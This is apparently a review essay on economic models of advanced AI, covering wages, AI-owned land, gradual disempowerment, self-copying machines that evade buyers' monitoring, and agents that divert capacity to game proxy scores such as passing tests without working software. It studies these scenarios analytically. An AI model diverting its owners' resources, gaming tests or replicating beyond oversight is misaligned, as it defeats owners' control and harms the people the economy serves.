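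Suppose anyone can buy unlimited AI time at $0.50 an hour. In an hour, the AI can write as many letters as a person can, or do ten times as much engineering. A person's hour is therefore worth $0.50 if spent on letters and $0.05 if spent on engineering. The person has a comparative advantage in letters and should do that work, but no customer will pay more than $0.50 for an hour of it, because an AI will do it for that price. Twelve hours of letter writing bring in $6. If food and a room cost $15 a day, the person cannot live on that income, even though they have gained from trade.

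Cheap AI labour would also lower the price of food, but only the part that pays for labour. Producing food takes land and energy too, and AI systems might be bidding for both.

Restrepo explains why specialisation doesn't protect people's wages. In the textbook example of trade between two countries, only one has to specialise. If the other is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Restrepo argues that the AI economy is the large country, so people sell at its prices whatever occupation they choose.

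The best case for high wages is in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a blog post that the economist Noah Smith reposted in 2026 with clarifications. In its example, a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the appointment. As long as compute is scarce enough to be worth $2,000, it should go to engineering and the human should see the patient.

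The doctor's wage in this example depends on compute staying expensive. Suppose builders add data centres until the same amount of compute rents for $900. A patient who uses the AI is then $100 better off after paying for it, so the human doctor can charge at most $100 for an appointment worth $200. If compute rents for $800 or less, the human doctor can't charge anything.

Smith replies that AI will stay expensive because a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for it and because chip factories cost more with every generation. Both could remain true for a long time. But higher prices also encourage people to build more compute, and he accepts that his argument needs some limit that applies to AI and not to people. Without one, people could end up like horses, which motor vehicles replaced despite their comparative advantage in pulling things, because the land and care they needed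 had better uses. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) also centers on the shortage of land that lowers wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Technology can offset the shortage for a while, but if productivity grew even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is hard to reconcile with physics.

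In a purely human economy, wages could not stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI workers remove that floor, and the lowest sustainable wage becomes the cost of an AI's energy. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, though the model doesn't produce these estimates. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

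### A model in which the strongest AI trades only with itself

In all these models, people and AI systems trade in the same markets. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, ask whether they would trade at all. In their model, each agent, human or AI, spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on other agents' products. The total amount of money is fixed, and whatever an agent spends becomes the seller's money in the next period. Each agent chooses its fractions to get the most utility per period in the long run, taking the others' choices as given.

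With two agents, suppose A spends a fraction p of its money on B, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. If a dollar gives A utility a when spent on its own products and b when spent on B's, A's utility per period is

V(A) = q·[p·b + (1 − p)·a] / (p + q)

Buying from B gives A better products but leaves it with less money. Let a be A's utility per dollar from its own products and b its utility per dollar from B's. If B spends everything on A, A can either buy nothing from B, keep all the money and get a, or spend everything on B, hold half the money and get b/2. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile only if b is at least 2a. The same reasoning applies to B, so Cai and colleagues find that trade can occur in equilibrium only if each agent can at least double its utility per dollar by buying from the other.

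This can leave both agents worse off. Suppose they start with half a dollar each, and each gets a benefit of 1 from a dollar spent on itself and 1.8 from a dollar spent on the other. If both spent everything on each other, each would get 0.9 per period. But either could get 1 by refusing to buy while the other kept buying, so both refuse and each gets 0.5. Refusing to trade would still be an equilibrium even if each agent found the other's products three times as good as its own. In that case there would also be an equilibrium in which each spends half its money on the other, and one in which each spends all of it.

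In this model, a superintelligence gets more utility per dollar from its own products than from anyone else's. It buys only from itself, so money paid to it never returns to the other agents. Anyone who regularly spends even a small fraction of their money on it ends up with none in the long run. The others therefore buy nothing from it, provided they can get some utility without it. In a version with two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs still buy only from themselves or each other, and the humans do likewise.

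In a numerical example, one seller offers an agent 9.8 per dollar but spends only 1 percent of its money on that agent, while another offers 1 per dollar but spends half its money on the agent. The agent does slightly better by spending everything on the second seller, getting about 0.274 per period instead of 0.271. Although it gets less per dollar, it holds 27 percent of all the money, compared with less than 3 percent if it buys from the first seller.

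The word "useless" in the title depends on how the model treats time and prices. The model counts only the long run, so a person in it would refuse to buy a cure for a fatal disease if the money would never come back. Cai and colleagues leave discounting, different types of products and a growing money supply to future work. In the model, a dollar also buys the same utility however much money the seller has. In an ordinary market, people running out of money would lower their prices until the AI found something worth buying from them. Comparative advantage works through such price changes, so a model without them cannot show that comparative advantage fails.

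The most important omission is competition for scarce resources. In the model, people who stop trading with the superintelligence can still produce for themselves as before, because it uses no land, energy or minerals that they need. If these resources were scarce, people who needed land would have to outbid the AI economy for it, as in Restrepo's zone without AI, so a superintelligence that sold them nothing could still make them poorer. Higher rents would make up for this only as long as people owned the land.

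## The view that AI is an independent owner and consumer

An AI whose wages only cover its upkeep has nothing left to buy land with. It is much better off if it already owns some, because it collects rent that competition from copies cannot take away. The assets AI systems own besides their labour may therefore matter more than whether they keep their wages.

In several talks in 2018 and 2019, Korinek set out a framework in which people and machines both earn income, own property and use up resources. Korinek's CV (2024) still lists the paper behind the talks, "The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents", as a working paper.

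### One description for people and machines

Economists usually describe people and machines in different words. Korinek puts the two descriptions next to each other to show that they have the same parts:

| | People in an ordinary model | Machines in an ordinary model | Either one in Korinek's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they take in | consumption | investment | absorption |
| What they supply | labour | capital services | factor services |
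| What governs their behaviour | preferences | technology | a rule equivalent to preferences |
| How their numbers change | population growth | a law of motion for capital | a law of motion |

The law of motion is

L′ = G(x)·L

where L is the number of people or machines this year, L′ is the number next year, and x is what each of them absorbs. The growth function G gives the factor by which their numbers change. A modeller can describe an entity as maximising its utility or as maximising G, and Korinek treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

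Numbers stay constant when each entity absorbs exactly its subsistence amount s, so that G(s) = 1. For ordinary capital, next year's stock is whatever has not worn out plus new investment. That makes G equal to 1 − δ + x, where δ is the fraction that wears out, so a machine's subsistence is the cost of replacing its worn parts. For people in poor countries, Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, uses

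G(x) = (1 + n)·min(1, x/s)

The population grows at its normal rate n if people have enough to live on. If they don't, it grows more slowly or shrinks. For example, if people need 10 units but receive 8, and n is 1 percent, the population falls by about 19 percent.

This doesn't describe rich countries, where families have not had more children as incomes rose. For those countries, Korinek counts people in efficiency units, so spending on education and health care increases L even if the population stays the same. The number of people in his model is best read as a measure of the resources people command, not a forecast of births.

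The framework also covers horses, which lived in symbiosis with people until tractors replaced them, and corporations, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control. For advanced AI, Korinek relies on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, whatever its final goal. An AI with limited wants would fit this description less well.

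### What the economy can sustain

Output comes from human labour Lh, machine labour Lm and a fixed factor T, such as land or energy:

Y = F(Ah·Lh, Am·Lm, T)

Ah and Am are the productivities of people and machines. Markets clear when people and machines together absorb everything the economy produces:

Xh + Xm = Y

Korinek's absorption frontier is the set of combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain indefinitely. His earlier slides call it the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows until the food supply limits it. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a lecture on the same themes, describes land as the most important factor of production in Malthus's time.

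describes Malthus's time as one in which land was the most important factor of production.

For a single good, Korinek uses the function

Y = T^α·(Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−α)

Suppose α is one half, T is 10,000, and every person and machine needs 10 units of output a year. Output is then 100·√(H + a·M), where H is the number of people, M is the number of machines, and a is the number of people whose work one machine does. Without machines, the economy can sustain 100 people, who produce and consume 1,000 units a year.

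If a machine does only one person's work, the economy can sustain any combination of people and machines that adds up to 100, so each machine takes the place of one person.

Machines start to help people when a machine adds more to output than it absorbs. In an economy of 100 people, the first machine adds 5a and needs 10, so it has to do the work of more than two people. Doing slightly more than one person's work for the same upkeep is not enough, because the machine has to share the land with everyone else. In Korinek's general condition, machines are worth having if

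(1−α)·Am/sm > Ah/sh

where sm and sh are the subsistence needs of a machine and a person. If each machine does the work of six people, the frontier includes these points:

| People | Machines | Output | Land that people own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | all |
| 180 | 120 | 3,000 | all |
| 100 | 400 | 5,000 | 36% |
| 0 | 600 | 6,000 | none |

People and machines increase together until there are 120 machines, because each machine produces a surplus that people can live on. One more machine would add less than 10 to output, so its wage would not cover its upkeep. It could survive only if it had some other income, such as rent.

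Who owns the land therefore determines where on the frontier the economy ends up. With 120 machines, people own all the land, and each person lives on 1.67 in wages and 8.33 in rent. With 400 machines, AI systems own 64 percent of the land, and each machine earns 6 in wages and 4 in rent. As the number of machines rises from 120 to 600, output doubles and the number of people falls from 180 to zero.

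### How machines could come to own land

Korinek describes several ways AI systems could gain control of resources. Within the law, they could start with an endowment or accumulate property because they are more productive or more patient than people.

Higher productivity is a less reliable way for machines to acquire land than patience. In the example with 180 people and 120 machines, if each machine suddenly does the work of ten people instead of six, its wage rises from 10 to about 13.5, and the machines together have about 415 a year left after upkeep. If land sells for twenty times its yearly rent, they could buy about 1 percent of it in a year. But the same surplus makes it profitable to build more machines, and competition from them would push the wage back down to 10, so the original machines would need to buy land before the new ones arrived. A patient landowner can keep buying more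 land with the rent from what it already owns.

Outside the law, an AI could use its superior intelligence to extract more than its upkeep, or it could take resources by force. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, also distinguishes property rights from actual control over how resources are allocated.

Korinek concludes that if machine productivity keeps growing, both the human wage and the number of people go to zero, with three exceptions. People survive if AI systems have no property rights, in which case the number of people stays at the human maximum (180 in the example). They also survive if AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human consumption goods, or if AI systems need some good that only human labour can produce.

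AI systems would very likely have some use for land and energy. Human labour is essential to them today because people still build and run chip factories and power stations, but that could change as robots improve.

The condition about property is stricter than the numerical example requires. People need to keep a steady fraction of the land, but not all of it. If they keep 36 percent while machines go from doing the work of six people to doing the work of 26, the number of people the economy can sustain rises from 100 to about 394, because rents rise faster than wages fall. For the decline that Korinek predicts to happen, people would have to sell their land, lose it, or never have owned any.

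In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz discuss how humanity might escape a "Malthusian destiny" if technology creates superhuman intelligence. According to an account of this work from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, rich people who enhance their own intelligence could push everyone else below subsistence, just as machines could.

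### Whether production needs human buyers

With 600 machines and no people, the example economy produces 6,000, and the machines absorb all of it. They buy electricity, repairs and replacement parts from one another. Korinek uses this case to reject what he calls the fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand.

Many people find this conclusion strange because they think production ends in something a person consumes. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, asks what happens when no one can afford what robots produce. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, raises a similar question with the example of an island that has 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders to catch fish and harvest coconuts, and spend all their wages on food. If the workers lost their wages, the 10 owners could hardly eat all the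 fish themselves.

But owners can also spend their income on nets, ladders and machines. Suppose an economy can produce 100. Workers earn and spend 60, and owners earn and spend 40. Automation then moves 40 of income from workers to owners. If the owners go on spending only 40, total spending falls to 60, and firms cut production. If they spend the extra 40 on new machines, firms can still sell everything they make.

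AI could cause a slump in an economy like today's. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which AI raises productivity but reduces workers' share of income. Demand may fall because workers spend a large part of what they earn. Fornaro and Wolf find that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which lower wages reduce demand, which lowers other firms' profit margins and leads them to adopt AI faster. The loop could be severe because highly paid workers do much of the spending and are the most exposed to AI.

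Both papers are about income that moves from people who spend it to people who may not, but neither shows that the spender has to be human. Korinek's model, by contrast, shows that a machine-only economy could keep going, but it can't rule out a slump on the way there because its market-clearing condition assumes that somebody absorbs all output. AI owners that piled up money and bought nothing would depress production just as human owners would.

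A machine-only economy must also be able to make everything machines need. If it could not make chips without human technicians, for example, AI systems would have to pay those technicians enough to live on.

### Machine absorption in today's economy

Korinek argues that resources have already been shifting towards machines. He divides US spending in the second quarter of 2018 into human consumption (68 percent of GDP), machine absorption (18 percent) and government spending, which humans and machines share (17 percent). The total exceeds 100 percent because the United States imported more than it exported. He thinks the machine figure is much too low, because the national accounts treat most of what AI systems absorb as firms' ordinary running costs.

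In another way, the figure is too high, because it includes all private investment. Some of that investment pays for houses, which people live in, and most of the rest pays for equipment whose earnings go to human owners. Counting this spending as machine absorption fits Korinek's definition, but it doesn't show that people have lost anything to machines.

His related point, that an economy's growth rate depends on what its members buy, is more useful. Suppose an investment earns 5 percent in a year when the price of computing equipment falls by 20 percent and the price of what people consume rises by 3 percent. A human owner can then buy about 2 percent more, while an AI owner that spends everything on computing can buy about 31 percent more. An AI could therefore earn a much higher real return than a human with the same investments.

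According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek estimated that the AI economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. Part of that gap comes from falling computer prices, and that part would be the same if people owned every machine.

### Two economies side by side

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka describe what could happen if AI systems began to control their own earnings. Companies might hand over this control under competitive pressure, or AI systems might take it. Growiec and colleagues suggest AI systems could then operate through legal personhood, through human "puppets", or illegally.

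If AI systems respect human property, both people and AI systems accumulate capital. The fraction of capital that AI systems own, ζK, starts between zero and one and tends to one. People's share of the economy shrinks toward zero, although they may own more than before.

Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all capital at first, and their capital grows by 20 percent a year while people's grows by 2 percent. AI systems would own half of the total after about 28 years and 97 percent after 50. By then, people would own 2.7 times as much capital as they did at the start.

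Growiec and colleagues expect that inequality among people may fall in this situation, after an initial rise. The human economy runs on human-owned capital and human work, and uses AI at most as a tool. Human thinking stays scarce there, so a substantial share of income still goes to wages, which are spread more evenly than capital.

These predictions depend on keeping the two economies apart. If people could buy shares in the AI economy, their capital would earn the same high return, and ζK would tend to one only if AI systems saved more or had enough other income to invest. Inequality among people would also be very different, since those who bought shares early would become much richer than those who lived on wages. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave preferences and markets unspecified, so they do not derive how much each side saves or explain why people would keep their money in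 the slower economy. The rise of ζK to one is therefore plausible, but it does not follow from their equations.

Growiec and colleagues' production function also has no fixed factor, so a growing AI economy takes nothing from the human economy, whereas in Korinek's framework the two compete for land and energy. They do mention that two economies on a finite planet might come into conflict over such resources, and they warn that a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property altogether.

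### Losing influence without becoming poorer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction without a mathematical model. In what it calls relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms but lose economic influence. They may still benefit from growth through investments, government transfers or a basic income, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to human needs.

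In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. The two economies that Growiec and colleagues describe resemble relative disempowerment, but the competition for a fixed factor that Korinek describes can produce absolute disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people now because it depends on their spending and work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. People can buy what they want mainly because they do useful work. If AI replaces that work, people lose much of their purchasing power and the leverage they get from strikes and boycotts. Firms that insist on close human oversight may also lose out to firms that let AI decide.

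This view covers control, which ownership fractions can miss. People might hold all the shares in a company and still have little say in what it does, if AI systems choose its investments and suppliers too quickly for anyone to follow. Korinek (2026) argues in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* that economists have thought a lot about AI that calculates or advises, but have barely begun to think about AI that makes decisions within objectives people set, or sets its own objectives.

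Without a model, however, it is hard to tell disempowerment from ordinary saving. Human owners who expected high returns might also spend most of the economy's output on data centres for many years and consume the proceeds later. The two cases differ in whether people could stop investing and consume more if they wanted to, but Kulveit and colleagues give no way to measure that. They also don't estimate how fast people would lose influence, or what share of capital people would need to own to keep it.

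## The view that AI takes output its owners never granted it

Owners who can't check how AI systems run their companies may lose most of what those companies produce, even if they keep every share. Shareholders have long had a similar problem with managers who spend company money on things shareholders would not have approved. Diversion occurs when an AI system uses its owner's resources for a purpose the owner did not authorise. An AI needs no income, property or legal rights to do this, so laws against AI ownership would not prevent it.

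Economists have mostly studied whether market prices would limit how much output AI systems divert from their owners without permission. In one model, competition between AI systems gradually changes their aims until people consume nothing. In another, the aims stay fixed and prices limit diversion, at least as long as the diversion does not put the whole economy at risk.

### Machines that copy their own software

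Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, start with an economy that uses hardware H and electricity E. It divides its output between consumption goods C and new hardware H′:

C + H′ = F(H, E)

The supply of electricity is fixed at 1. The economy has to replace all its hardware each period, so people can consume at most F(H,1) − H. Their consumption is highest when one more unit of hardware adds exactly one unit of output.

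For example, let F(H,E) = 4HE/(H+E). This function breaks one of the paper's assumptions, the Inada condition, under which the extra output per unit of added hardware grows without limit as the amount of hardware approaches zero. Here it rises only to 4, but this doesn't affect the results below.

| Hardware | Output | Used to replace hardware | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
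| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People are best off with 1 unit of hardware. With 3 units, the economy produces more, but the machines use up all of it to replace themselves.

In Ely and Szentes's model, each machine is a unit of hardware with a program described by a single number, h. The machine first makes h new machines, each with a copy of its program, and then puts its remaining output into consumption goods. People own the firms and the electricity. Firms choose how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always turn a machine off, but they cannot rewrite its program.

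In the efficient economy, every machine has h = 1, so it makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumption goods. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.5. Each of them makes 1.5 copies and only half a unit for people. If firms treat all machines alike, the number of altered machines grows by half every generation, while the normal ones only replace themselves. If there were one altered machine for every million normal ones, the altered machines would take about 34 generations to become as numerous as the normal ones.

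Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if no small group of altered machines can outgrow the others.

### What buyers know about a machine

If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, every competitive equilibrium is efficient, and some are stable. In the example, electricity costs 1 per unit. Suppose normal machines also sell for 1, while machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm with a normal machine earns 1 from consumption goods and 1 from the new machine, and together these cover the cost of its old machine and its electricity. A firm with an h = 1.5 machine could sell only half a unit of consumption goods and none of the copies. It would lose money by turning the machine on, so the altered machines disappear.

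Transparency makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because there is also an equilibrium in which every machine sells for 1, whatever its program. The h = 1.5 machine then earns 0.5 from consumption goods and 1.5 from its copies. Its owner breaks even and has no reason to turn it off, so the altered machines spread.

If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. An efficient equilibrium still exists, but any machine with h above 1 can invade it. The only stable equilibrium has no human consumption. In the example economy, this equilibrium has 3 units of hardware, and each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy of itself. No other program can copy itself faster, so none can invade.

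People still own all the firms and electricity in this equilibrium, but neither earns anything, because the prices of machines and electricity have fallen to zero. A firm that could find a normal machine would make a large profit by running it on free electricity and selling the consumption goods. But buyers cannot recognise a normal machine, and the machines that remain produce only more machines however much electricity they get, so turning some of them off would not bring consumption back.

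Hadfield and Koh describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The theorem assumes complete markets, but in this model machines that behave differently must have the same price. The outcome is wasteful because people could consume 1 instead of 0 with normal software and a third of the hardware. By contrast, in an efficient economy where AI owners consume nearly everything, people could gain only if those owners gave something up.

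### Why a little noise is enough

In practice, buyers would have partial information about a machine. Ely and Szentes assume that buyers see a signal equal to the number of machines the seller produced plus a random error between −a and a. When a is small, monitoring is almost perfect.

A normal firm produces one machine, so its signal lies between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers pay the normal price for any machine with a signal in that range. An altered machine is exposed only if its signal goes above 1 + a. Even if buyers then destroy everything it made, its kind grows each generation by a factor of at least

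h · G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. For a normal machine, this equals 1. A slightly higher h has two effects, which appear in the derivative:

G(1 + a − h) − h · g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the probability density of the error. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and it is close to 1 when h is close to 1. The second term is the added risk of exposure, and it is close to 0 because a machine that makes only slightly too many copies is exposed only when the error is almost as large as it can be, which is very rare. Some small increase in copying therefore benefits the machine no matter how precise the signal is, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable. The equilibrium with no human consumption remains stable because no machine in it can make more than one copy.

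The proof shows which way the economy drifts but not how fast. Suppose errors can be as large as 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1 percent too many copies is exposed 0.5 percent of the time, so its kind grows by about 0.5 percent per generation. It would take about 2,800 generations to grow from one in a million machines to half of them. If errors can only be as large as 0.01, the most successful altered machines make just 0.01 percent too many copies and need about 276,000 generations. That would be about 31 years for software that copied itself every hour, and longer than humans have existed for hardware that people replace every few years.

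The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1 percent too many copies would be exposed 5 percent of the time. Buyers who destroyed exposed machines would then stop this type of machine from spreading. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability density of the errors is continuous, so it falls to zero without a jump at the largest possible error.

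Even with a smooth density, buyers have little reason to reject machines with high signals while altered machines are rare. A machine with a signal of 1.095 is then almost certainly normal, so a buyer will pay full price for it. A regulator could scrap it anyway. When errors go up to 0.1 and large ones are rare, scrapping the half percent of normal output with the highest signals would roughly cancel the advantage of making extra copies. The theorem shows that competitive prices cannot contain the altered machines, but it does not rule out containing them by other means.

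### Whether people would let it happen

The assumption that people cannot rewrite or replace a machine's program is strong. Developers today keep old versions of their software and can reinstall them. In the model, a single clean copy could restart the efficient economy, as long as people could put it on new hardware. People would also have plenty of warning, since consumption would have to fall a long way before it reached zero. Ely and Szentes test only whether a small number of altered machines can spread, and do not follow the economy from there to the point where people consume nothing.

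*The Selfish Machine* objects to evolutionary arguments of this kind in general. People choose which AI systems to keep, so they can select for traits they like, such as obedience, much as farmers bred docile animals. The paper argues that even ruthless market competition would therefore probably not favour selfish AI, though AI systems could become very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision.

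This objection is strongest when people can see the trait they are selecting for, as farmers could with aggression in their animals. The firms in Ely and Szentes's model would pay more for machines that serve people, but they cannot reliably select them because small differences between machines are hidden.

### An AI with mixed aims

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies AI agents whose aims do not change. Each firm owns an amount A of AI capacity and lets an agent decide how to use it. The agent puts an amount b into an unauthorised task and the remaining A − b into useful work. The unauthorised task might be finding a way to pass a software test without writing software that works. The agent chooses b to maximise

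m(X)·Π(A − b) + ψ·ln(1 + b/b0)

Π is the firm's profit, and m(X) is the fraction of that profit the owners can expect to keep when total diversion in the economy is X. The second term is a proxy score, which measures apparent success that is worth nothing to the owner. ψ (psi) sets how much weight the agent gives the score, and b0 sets how quickly the appeal of more diversion fades. The owner knows the agent's aims but can't control what it does with the capacity.

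If the agent diverts anything, it stops at the point where

m(X)·Π′(A − b) = ψ/(b0 + b)

The left side is the profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the gain in the proxy score.

Market prices affect the left side. When agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have fewer AI services for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, so agents have more to lose by diverting it. Pinter calls this price discipline.

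The wage adds less to this restraint than the name suggests. Suppose, as in one of Pinter's examples, that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.4 percent and a 1 percent increase in useful AI raises it by 0.2 percent. If useful AI falls by half and the wage stays the same, the profit from one more unit rises by 59 percent because useful AI has become scarce. When the wage also falls, by 13 percent, that profit rises by 74 percent.

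Price discipline also requires the agent to care about profit. Pinter suggests it might care because the firm's revenue pays for its computing budget. An agent that valued only the proxy score would divert everything, no matter how far wages fell.

### How shared risk weakens price discipline

Diversion can also harm other firms, for instance if an agent breaks into systems that many of them use. Pinter assumes that a common loss hits the whole economy with probability

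q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ (xi) measures how quickly the risk rises with diversion. The loss leaves people with only a fraction ρ (rho) of their income, so the share of profit that owners can expect to keep is m(X) = 1 − (1 − ρ)·q(X).

The loss reduces profits but leaves the proxy score alone. An agent that expects a lot of diversion elsewhere therefore has less reason to do useful work, since the profits will probably be lost anyway. Its own diversion then adds to the risk. This feedback can produce several equilibria from the same starting conditions. In an economy that would produce 1 with no diversion, Pinter's example has three:

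| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Expected human consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.17 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.015 |

Near the equilibria at 3 and 87 percent, small errors in agents' expectations shrink as agents revise them, while around 35 percent such errors grow. Human consumption in the worst equilibrium is almost as low as in Ely and Szentes's, but for a different reason. The economy still produces about two thirds of its potential output, and the common loss then destroys nearly all of it.

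The example uses extreme numbers, including a common loss that destroys 99 percent of output. The feedback also requires that the loss not lower the proxy score. If the loss lowered the score and profits by the same proportion, the risk would no longer affect the agent's choice, though people would still suffer from it.

An agent can have misaligned aims without acting on them. In the example, agents may divert nothing when ψ is at most 0.020, because the first bit of diversion would cost more in profit than it gained in score. But from about 0.017, an equilibrium with high diversion also exists, and above about 0.027 it is the only one. A small increase in how much agents value the score could cause a sudden jump in diversion. Reversing the increase might not lower diversion again, because the high-diversion equilibrium would still exist.

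### Too much or too little AI

Owners who decide how much AI capacity to install ignore some of its effects on everyone else. Pinter finds three such effects in a one-sector economy, and all three lead owners to invest too much. More AI capacity raises the demand for workers and therefore wages, which makes useful AI less profitable and encourages diversion. More diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which gives agents another reason to divert. The loss also harms people directly. In Pinter's example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

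This conclusion applies to economies where the feedback from risk is fairly weak. At an unstable equilibrium, such as the one with 35 percent diversion, slightly more capacity would instead make people better off.

In an economy with two sectors, owners may install too little AI. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want the two together. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful, and software becomes relatively scarce and rises in price. The agents in software firms then have more to gain from useful work, so they divert less of their capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, agents in one sector divert 61 percent of their capacity and those in the other divert 0.25 percent. Adding capacity to the low-diversion sector reduces total diversion slightly and makes people better off.

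A tax on AI capacity would therefore help in one of these sectors and hurt in the other. Pinter varied the agents' preferences in 27 ways and found that slightly more investment in the low-diversion sector helped in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25 cases it also increased total diversion, but the extra production outweighed the extra risk. The result disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, because the price of software then rises too little to hold back the agents in that sector. A regulator would need to know a lot about each sector to use this exception.

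Spending on verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn, has a similar complication. If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, which raises wages, and the higher wages partly undo the improvement. Pinter finds that extra verification does not always make people better off when AI capacity stays the same, but that moving a little spending from capacity to verification does, because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

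### Asking language models for the numbers

To gauge realistic values, Pinter prompted four language models, three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. The central estimates were that agents would divert 1 to 6.5 percent of capacity if there were no common risk, that diverting 10 percent would bring a 0.5 to 2.5 percent chance of a common loss, and that people would keep 80 to 90 percent of their income after such a loss.

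With these values, Pinter's model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. The feedback from risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These figures are very weak evidence about real firms, because nobody measured how any AI agent actually used its capacity. The low level of diversion came from the language models' answers, so the economic model shows only that shared risk would not raise it much. The twelve answers are also not independent, since language models learn from much of the same text.

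The models' estimates of the risk were also much more uncertain than their central values suggest. Their high estimates of the chance of a common loss ranged from 8 to 30 percent, and their low estimates of the income people would keep ranged from 25 to 60 percent. Two of the 36 scenarios they described imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter could produce three equilibria by combining values from within one response's ranges, although no model had proposed that combination.

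### When AI systems' aims can change

In Pinter's model, agents gain nothing lasting by diverting their firms' capacity, and an agent that diverts half of it does not become more common the following year. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, the machines that take the most from people also leave the most copies of themselves, so a small flaw in one machine can eventually spread throughout the economy.

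Agents like Pinter's could become more dangerous in the same way. If they could use diverted capacity to run more copies of themselves, those with a higher ψ would spread, and the average ψ could rise past the level at which only high diversion remains. Price discipline would slow this but probably not stop it, because selection would also favour agents that cared less about profit. Stopping it would require some other pressure that favours agents that serve people.

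In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could supply that pressure themselves, without human control. In his model, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each farm's agent decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more take over more of the farms that die, so generosity to people is a disadvantage. But each agent follows a written constitution that its trading partners can read, and agents can refuse to trade with selfish partners.

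A rule of sharing beer and refusing to trade with selfish farms does not last. When all farms follow it, a farm that shares but never refuses to trade does equally well. Such farms can gradually become more common until selfish farms can spread unpunished. Chassang finds that a stricter rule can resist any small invasion. Under this rule, agents share with people and refuse to trade with anyone who breaks any part of the rule, including the refusal to trade.

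The strict rule still fails if mutations keep occurring. If its followers send half their beer to people, selfish farms outgrow them unless the followers make up more than two thirds of the population. With only ten farms and rare mutations, these followers would dominate about 0.2 percent of the time in the long run, and even less with more farms.

Chassang's remedy is a flexible rule. His "pragmatic" agents share with people and exclude others only when they form a large enough majority, and otherwise act like selfish agents. This removes their disadvantage when they are few. In a population of only pragmatic and selfish agents, the pragmatic ones dominate at least half the time if the majority they require is large enough. People receive nothing from them until they reach that majority.

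Chassang also simulated 100 farms run by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, over 100 rounds. He ran each starting constitution ten times:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse partners who don't enforce the rule | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
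| Relax the rules when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

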